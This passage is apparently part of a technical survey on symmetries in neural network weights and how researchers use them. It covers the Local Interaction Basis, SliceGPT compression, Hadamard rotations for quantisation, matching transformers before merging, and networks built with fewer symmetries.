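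The method depends on two strong assumptions about the Hessian, that activations and gradients can be averaged separately and that layers are nearly independent of each other. In a purely linear network, a closely related version provably reduces each layer to separate one-to-one connections, but there is no such proof for nonlinear networks.

### Tests on small networks

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a less computationally demanding version that uses gradients of the next layer's features instead of the final outputs. They started at the last layer, where they used PCA, and worked backwards, so a feature that no later layer used dropped out. They first subtracted the average activations and turned biases into weights on an extra coordinate that always equals 1. They also treated the variance in layer norm as a separate feature, because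 it would otherwise connect every input feature to every output feature.

The method measures how strongly one feature affects another by averaging the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations and multiplying it by the feature's value. It then removes the weakest connections until performance falls below a chosen level. The fewer connections a network needs, the simpler its description in that basis. PCA is the baseline.

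One test used transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. Such models usually represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so the researchers knew roughly which features to expect. Across five random seeds, they counted about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer with PCA and 3 with the new basis. In the attention layer, the new basis always needed fewer connections to keep 99.9% accuracy, but in the MLP it needed fewer in only three of the five models. Its features matched single frequencies no more consistently than PCA's did. An algorithm for finding modules separated the frequencies only some of the time.

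The results were better on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and were only 47–48% accurate. For every layer and seed, the new basis needed fewer connections than PCA. In the network that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value.

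The method also found a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports their interpretation, although the test gives the network information about the right answer.

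### Language models, and a change of approach

On GPT-2 Small, the new basis was hardly better than PCA. A token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variation in the basis's first four directions, but PCA gave much the same result. One later direction responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but also to examples that didn't fit that pattern. Others had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues judged the features of sparse autoencoders easier to interpret.

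They could remove 80–95% of the connections in GPT-2 Small in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they acknowledge is a large increase. The new basis did slightly better in some early attention layers and most MLPs, but the results were noisy. The advantage was more consistent in a model with one million parameters, where they could use more data. They say that even a similar improvement in GPT-2 Small would have left too many connections to be useful. They also found no evidence of modules in either language model.

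These results show that a basis can be independent of arbitrary coordinates and still not separate the features that researchers want to find. A basis has at most as many directions as the layer has coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models represent more features than that, by using overlapping directions for features that are rarely active together. If so, no change of basis can give every feature its own coordinate. They said they next aimed to develop a version of the method that allows more features than coordinates.

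In 2025, several members of the team, including Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Stefan Heimersheim, turned from activations to weights. They proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method meant to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input. The sum can have more components than a layer has coordinates, so the method avoids the limit that a basis imposes. They first tested it on toy models.

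## Rotating, compressing and merging trained models

The free choice of coordinates is mostly a nuisance when interpreting a network, but it is useful when compressing or merging networks, because an operation that does a lot of damage at one point on an orbit may do very little at another. One first moves the weights along the orbit, which doesn't affect accuracy, to find a point where the next step does little damage. After checking that the outputs haven't changed, one deletes, rounds or averages the weights.

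### Deleting directions from the residual stream

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, with the values (3.08, 3.94) for one token and (−6.08, −7.94) for another. Deleting either coordinate would remove much of the signal. But if we rotate the stream so that its first axis points along (0.6, 0.8), the vectors become (5, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1), and deleting the second coordinate removes almost nothing.

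Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, compress language models this way:

1. Fold the gains and convert any layer norms to RMS norm, so that the stream can rotate freely.
2. Run the model on sample text and find the principal directions of the stream at each block.
3. Rotate the weights so that these directions become the coordinates, in order of how much the stream varies along them.
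4. Delete the last coordinates, along with the matching columns of the reading matrices and rows of the writing matrices.

The principal directions differ between blocks, so SliceGPT gives each block its own rotation. The skip connections then have to convert from one block's basis to the next, like the ones that van Nierop added to make the rotations independent.

These conversions add back some of the removed weights. A layer with a stream of width 4,096, four square attention matrices and a gated MLP with 11,008 neurons has 202 million weights. Cutting the width to 3,072 removes 51 million of them, but two conversion matrices add 19 million, so the layer shrinks by 16% instead of 25%.

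SliceGPT removed up to 25% of the parameters from LLaMA-2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99% of their original performance on tasks they hadn't been trained for. Phi-2, a much smaller model, kept 90%. The compressed LLaMA-2 needed about two-thirds of the original computation. Compression took a few hours on one graphics processor, with no retraining. Unlike methods that set scattered weights to zero, SliceGPT produces smaller, ordinary matrices, which run faster without special software.

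These models are now several generations old, but the method's main weakness applies to newer ones too. Principal directions show only where the stream varies, and a direction with little variation can still matter to the output if later weights amplify it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same rotation symmetry and, as its title indicates, takes the output into account when pruning.

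### Spreading outliers before rounding

Rounding saves memory by storing each number as a small integer times a shared step size. With 4 bits, the integers can run from −7 to 7, so the step has to be at least a seventh of the largest absolute value. One outlier therefore makes the step too coarse for all the other numbers.

Rounding the vector (21, 1, −1, 1) with a step of 3 gives (21, 0, 0, 0), because the three small entries all round to zero. The squared error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

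A Hadamard matrix has entries that are all 1 or −1, apart from a common scale, and its rows are perpendicular to each other. With four coordinates, one such matrix is

H = ½ [1 1 1 1; 1 −1 1 −1; 1 1 −1 −1; 1 −1 −1 1].

The matrix H preserves lengths, so it belongs to O(4). It turns the vector into (11, 9, 11, 11). The rounding step is now 11/7, or about 1.57, and rounding gives (11, 9.43, 11, 11). H is its own inverse, so applying it again returns the vector to its original coordinates, as (21.21, 0.79, −0.79, 0.79). The small entries remain nonzero, and the squared error has fallen from 3 to 0.18.

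Part of this improvement is luck, because three of the rotated entries are exactly seven steps, so they round without error. Squared rounding error is roughly proportional to the square of the step, so the error would normally be about a quarter of the original. The benefit can be larger in a wide model, because a Hadamard matrix spreads a single outlier over all d coordinates and divides its size by √d, which is 64 for a stream of width 4,096.

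A rotation can also make rounding worse. If the original vector were (11, 9, 11, 11), the same matrix would produce (21, 1, −1, 1) and raise the error from 0.18 to 3. Choosing the signs at random makes it unlikely that a vector will align this closely with a row of the matrix.

QuaRot, which Saleh Ashkboos and others published in 2024, uses Hadamard matrices with random signs as its rotations. The matrices that read from and write to the residual stream absorb its rotation, which therefore adds no work when the model runs. The hidden neurons of gated MLPs, and queries and keys with RoPE, have no suitable symmetry, so QuaRot rotates them while the model is running. Hadamard matrices suit this because a fast algorithm can apply one to 4,096 coordinates with only about 49,000 additions and subtractions, compared with 17 million multiplications for an arbitrary matrix.

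SpinQuant, published the same year by Zechun Liu and colleagues at Meta, trains some of the rotations instead of drawing them at random. Every rotation leaves the unrounded model's outputs unchanged, so the rotations can be trained to minimize the rounded model's loss. *GaugeQuant*, from 2026, also rotates the values inside attention heads. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training instead prevents outliers during training, which leaves fewer for a rotation to correct.

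### Why averaging two networks fails

Merging usually means averaging the weights of two networks with the same architecture, in the hope of combining their abilities. Averaging can fail even when both networks compute the same function. For example, network A might compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and network B might have the same two neurons in the opposite order. Their incoming weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

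At a fraction t of the way from A to B, the output is |1 − 2t| times |x|. If the mean square of x is 1, the mean squared error is (1 − |1 − 2t|)², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the path exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the ends, which is 1 here. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

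Continuous symmetries cause the same problem. Suppose two attention heads differ only by a rotation of their values through an angle θ in one plane. Averaging their value matrices and their output matrices multiplies that plane's contribution to W_O W_V by (1 + cos θ)/2, so a quarter turn halves the contribution and a half turn removes it.

Matching moves one network along its orbit until its weights are as close as possible to the other's. The score for a pair of hidden neurons, one from each network, is the dot product of their incoming weights and biases plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. In the example above, the original order scores 0. Swapping the neurons scores 4 and makes the networks identical, so the barrier disappears.

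In a deep network, the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. There is no known efficient way to find the best combination, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* updates one layer at a time while holding the others fixed.

### Matching attention heads

The rotation that best matches a head in one model to a head in another can be computed with a formula. Zhang and colleagues add W_Q W_Q′ᵀ and W_K W_K′ᵀ, where the primes mark the second model, along with similar terms for the biases. They factor the sum as UΣVᵀ. Applying VUᵀ to the first model's queries and keys brings them as close to the second model's as any rotation can. The values and outputs get their own rotation, computed the same way. The factorisation must be a singular value decomposition because U and V are different matrices, though Zhang and colleagues call it an eigendecomposition.

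They tested the method by merging language models that they had fine-tuned on different datasets. Matching raised the score by more than one point in 6 of 18 comparisons and changed it by less than a point in the other 12. The largest gain, from 10.80 to 23.30, came from a DeBERTa model that labelled names in unfamiliar text. Matching took under two seconds per pair of language models, so it can be worthwhile even for a small gain. However, two of the three merging methods have identical scores in all six columns before matching, which suggests a copying error or a method that had no effect.

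The small gains aren't surprising, because models fine-tuned from the same starting weights usually still share much the same coordinates. In a harder test with separately trained image classifiers, simple averaging scored 7.60% without matching and 10.22% with it, on a ten-class task where guessing scores about 10%. The published formulas compare heads in the same position, so they wouldn't correct a difference in head order. Zhang and colleagues report these scores but not the loss along the path.

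In the ICML 2026 paper that proves their equivalence theorem for attention, Tran and colleagues first match the order of the heads by comparing the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which don't depend on the basis inside a head. They then look for the best change of basis for each pair of heads, starting from the best rotation and improving it by gradient descent over all invertible matrices. With RoPE, the search for queries and keys splits into a separate small problem for each coordinate pair.

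In their comparison, they subtract each row's average from that row of W_QᵀW_K, on the grounds that shifting all scores by a constant doesn't change the softmax's output. But the subtraction changes each score in proportion to the sum of the key token's entries, so the output stays the same only if that sum is the same for every token, as it is after a layer norm with its gain folded in. Whether this condition holds affects which heads the method pairs, but the matched model keeps its function either way.

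Tran and colleagues tested transformers with six layers and four heads, on two image datasets and two text datasets. Each pair of models differed only in the first attention layer, which the researchers had reinitialised and retrained while keeping all other weights fixed. The chosen head order ranked, on average, between second and fifth out of the 24 possible orders. The loss barrier depended much more on the bases inside the heads:

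- With head order alone, 62–91% of the original barrier remained.
- With the best rotations as well, 10–16% remained.
- With general changes of basis, 7–12% remained.

The bases inside the heads therefore accounted for most of the barrier. But because the two models shared all their other weights, merging them was much easier than merging two separately trained transformers. When the researchers reinitialised all the attention and MLP blocks, the models were linearly connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text datasets, the researchers found no linear connection for any head order or random seed they tried.

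They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex on large datasets, but acknowledge that a path may exist that they didn't find. There is generally no way to certify that a match is the best possible.

### Learning the match from the loss

Two models can have close weights and still have a high loss on the path between them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* therefore also includes "learned matching", which first aligns the models so their weights are as close as possible, then trains the symmetry transformations to lower the loss along the path. These transformations include one rotation of the whole residual stream and reorderings of neurons and heads. The paper reports the first low- and zero-barrier paths between separately trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models.

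The paper also proposes "semi-permutations", which split a head or a ReLU neuron into weighted copies. The matrix for a semi-permutation must have a positive entry in each column and at most one in each row, so when two models have equal width, the matrix is square and is just an ordinary permutation. Semi-permutations therefore help only when one model is wider than the other. The paper also finds that "soft" permutations, which mix several neurons together, can improve the merged model. In general, though, they change the function the network computes, so they aren't symmetries.

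Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extend learned matching to publicly available models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. After folding the normalisation layers, they match:

- the rotation and overall scale of the residual stream
- the order of the attention heads and the bases inside them
- the order of the hidden neurons, and their scales in gated MLPs

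They choose the orders by comparing weights, keep them fixed, and train only the continuous transformations. They also transform both models instead of only one, which lowered the barrier for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model from 0.27 to 0.18. Transforming both can't create any new paths, because applying the same symmetry to both models leaves the function unchanged at every point between them, so only the difference between the two transformations matters. The extra freedom therefore seems to make the training easier.

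In the table, accuracy is measured on ImageNet. The language models' results are perplexities on WikiText. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Results at the two ends | Worst result on the matched path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 | 85.8% and 83.0% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
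| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

Before matching, ViT-Large's accuracy fell to 0.1% or less in the middle of the path, and Pythia-6.9B's perplexity rose to 558. Matching by weights alone hardly helped: it left ViT-Large's barrier at 6.48 and slightly raised Pythia-1B's, to 4.75. This makes the negative results of Tran and colleagues less conclusive, because their method also compares weights and doesn't train on the loss.

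The changes of basis inside the heads mattered here too. Without them, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.48 for a medium-sized vision transformer and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. In Pythia, the whole increase came from leaving out the value-output changes. Leaving out the query-key changes made no difference, perhaps because Pythia uses RoPE, which allows fewer of them.

The low barriers for language models need careful interpretation because Li and Shen trained and tested the transformations on WikiText. The transformations don't change either original model's function, so training them can't improve the ends of the path, but it can improve the points in between. A tenth of the way along the path, Pythia-6.9B has a perplexity of 9.7, well below both ends. The rise in loss to the worst point is 0.48 when measured from there, rather than 0.18. The training also adapted the intermediate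 models to WikiText.

Other tasks show a larger gap. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the unmatched average 35.5% and the matched one 64.4%. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do something, the corresponding scores were 71.0%, 54.4% and 56.4%. Matching recovered 60% of the lost accuracy on SciQ but only 12% on PIQA. Li and Shen suggest that training the transformations on more text might help.

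OLMo-7B's high barrier also shows that size alone doesn't determine the result. Li and Shen suspect that differences in data, initialisation and training are the cause, but their experiments don't separate these factors.

The straight path between two models depends on which parameters are averaged. Suppose one model has a gain of 2 and a following weight of 3, and another has a gain of 4 and a following weight of 1. Averaging the gains and weights separately gives 3 × 2 = 6. Folding each gain into its weight first gives 6 and 4, whose average is 5. Folding leaves the function of each original model unchanged but changes the models on the path between them, so barriers measured before and after folding aren't directly comparable.

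### Building networks with fewer symmetries

In matching experiments, researchers start with ordinary networks and try to undo their symmetries. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, instead used two methods to build networks with fewer symmetries and compared them with ordinary ones.

In a W-asymmetric network, a different subset of each neuron's incoming weights stays fixed at random values throughout training. Exchanging two neurons would move these fixed weights, so the architecture no longer allows it. In practice, this works well only if the fixed weights are much larger than typical initial weights.

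A σ-asymmetric network replaces the usual activation with sigmoid(Fx) ⊙ x, where F is a fixed random matrix and the sigmoid maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. F mixes the neurons, so reordering them before the activation no longer has the same effect as reordering them afterwards.

Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks from separate starting points, giving both networks in a pair the same fixed values. They then measured how much the loss rose at the midpoint between the two networks' weights. For comparison, they used Git Re-Basin, an established method, to match the neurons of ordinary networks.

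| Network and task | Ordinary | Ordinary, matched | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small images | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, small images | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, research papers | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

The W-asymmetric networks had the lowest barriers without any matching. They were generally about as far apart in weight space as ordinary networks, so shorter paths don't explain the low barriers.

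The Bayesian experiments fitted a single Gaussian to the posterior. An ordinary posterior has many equivalent peaks, which one Gaussian can't cover, so removing symmetries should help. On small images, a 20-layer ResNet scored about 82% with or without the fixed weights. A 110-layer ResNet improved from 75.7% to 77.4% with them, less than the variation between runs. Only a 16-layer MLP showed a large difference, scoring 13.5% in its ordinary form and 55.2% in its W-asymmetric form. The ordinary version barely trained, so the fixed weights may have helped by making a deep network easier to train rather than by removing peaks.

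Lim and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones. It fell steadily for 26% of ordinary ResNets, 87% of σ-asymmetric ones and all 300 W-asymmetric ones. Asymmetric networks tended to overfit less, but they could take longer to train, especially with settings that made them less like ordinary networks.

Because Lim and colleagues changed the architecture themselves, their experiment is better evidence about cause than a correlation between existing models would be. It shows that the change improved connectivity. But besides removing symmetries, the change reduced the number of trainable weights, added large random ones, and gave both networks in a pair a common set of values. Any of these could make the loss landscape simpler.

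Two of their results suggest that symmetry isn't the whole explanation. Networks with the σ-asymmetric activation provably have no permutation or scaling symmetries, but they had higher barriers than matched ordinary networks. Networks can have near-symmetries that cause similar problems, so removing the exact ones may not be enough. In another test, they trained models to predict a network's accuracy from its weights. Some predictors were designed to give the same output regardless of neuron order, yet even these did better on W-asymmetric networks. Permutations can't explain that improvement, although other symmetries might. The experiments covered MLPs, ResNets and graph networks, so they don't show how much symmetry matters in transformers.

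### Checking a symmetry move

An error in a symmetry transformation is easy to confuse with the damage from deleting, rounding or averaging parameters afterwards, so it helps to compare the model's outputs right after the transformation, before any of those steps. A correct transformation should change the logits by little more than 0.0001, as in Sweeney's tests.

Suppose the earlier model has gains of 2 and 1, a reading row of (1, 1) and a stream of (3, 4), which gives a reading of 2.83. If we turn the stream and the row by a quarter turn but forget to fold in the gains, the normalised stream is (−1.13, 0.85), and the gains change it to (−2.26, 0.85). The turned row (−1, 1) then gives a reading of 3.11 instead of 2.83. The model still runs without crashing, and someone who doesn't know how small rounding error should be could mistake the difference for it.

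If the outputs differ, comparing the two models one step at a time usually finds the mistake. After a rotation Q, the new residual stream should equal Q times the old one at every block, and the attention scores and hidden neurons should stay the same.

| Where the models first differ | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| At the embedding, after folding | Folding the final gains changed a matrix that also serves as the embedding | Make a separate copy of the unembedding before folding |
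| At the first matrix after a normalisation | Unfolded gains, or a layer norm that still subtracts the mean | Fold the gains and convert to RMS norm |
| In attention scores between different positions, but not between a position and itself | A query-key change that RoPE doesn't allow | Use one rotation and scale per coordinate pair |
| Only at the logits | A tied unembedding that can't absorb both the rotation and the final gains | Untie the matrices and fold the final gains |
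| Everywhere, by small amounts that shrink in higher precision | Rounding | Apply the move in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic |

Each test input needs several tokens. If there is only one token, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever its score, so even a wrong change to the queries and keys passes the test.

Low precision is especially risky for general changes of basis. The matrix [1 1; 1 1.001] is invertible, but in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so 1.001 rounds to 1 and the matrix loses its inverse. Rotations are safer because they don't stretch any direction. Li and Shen keep their invertible matrices well behaved by building each one from a rotation and a positive stretch. They still had to train the transformations for their two smallest Pythia models in 32-bit arithmetic because 16-bit training was unstable.

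Matching outputs on ordinary text don't prove that a transformation of the weights is an architectural symmetry, because changing a neuron that never fires on that text can also leave the outputs unchanged. Repeating the comparison with random weights, including random gains and biases, reveals most transformations that work only because of what the model learned.
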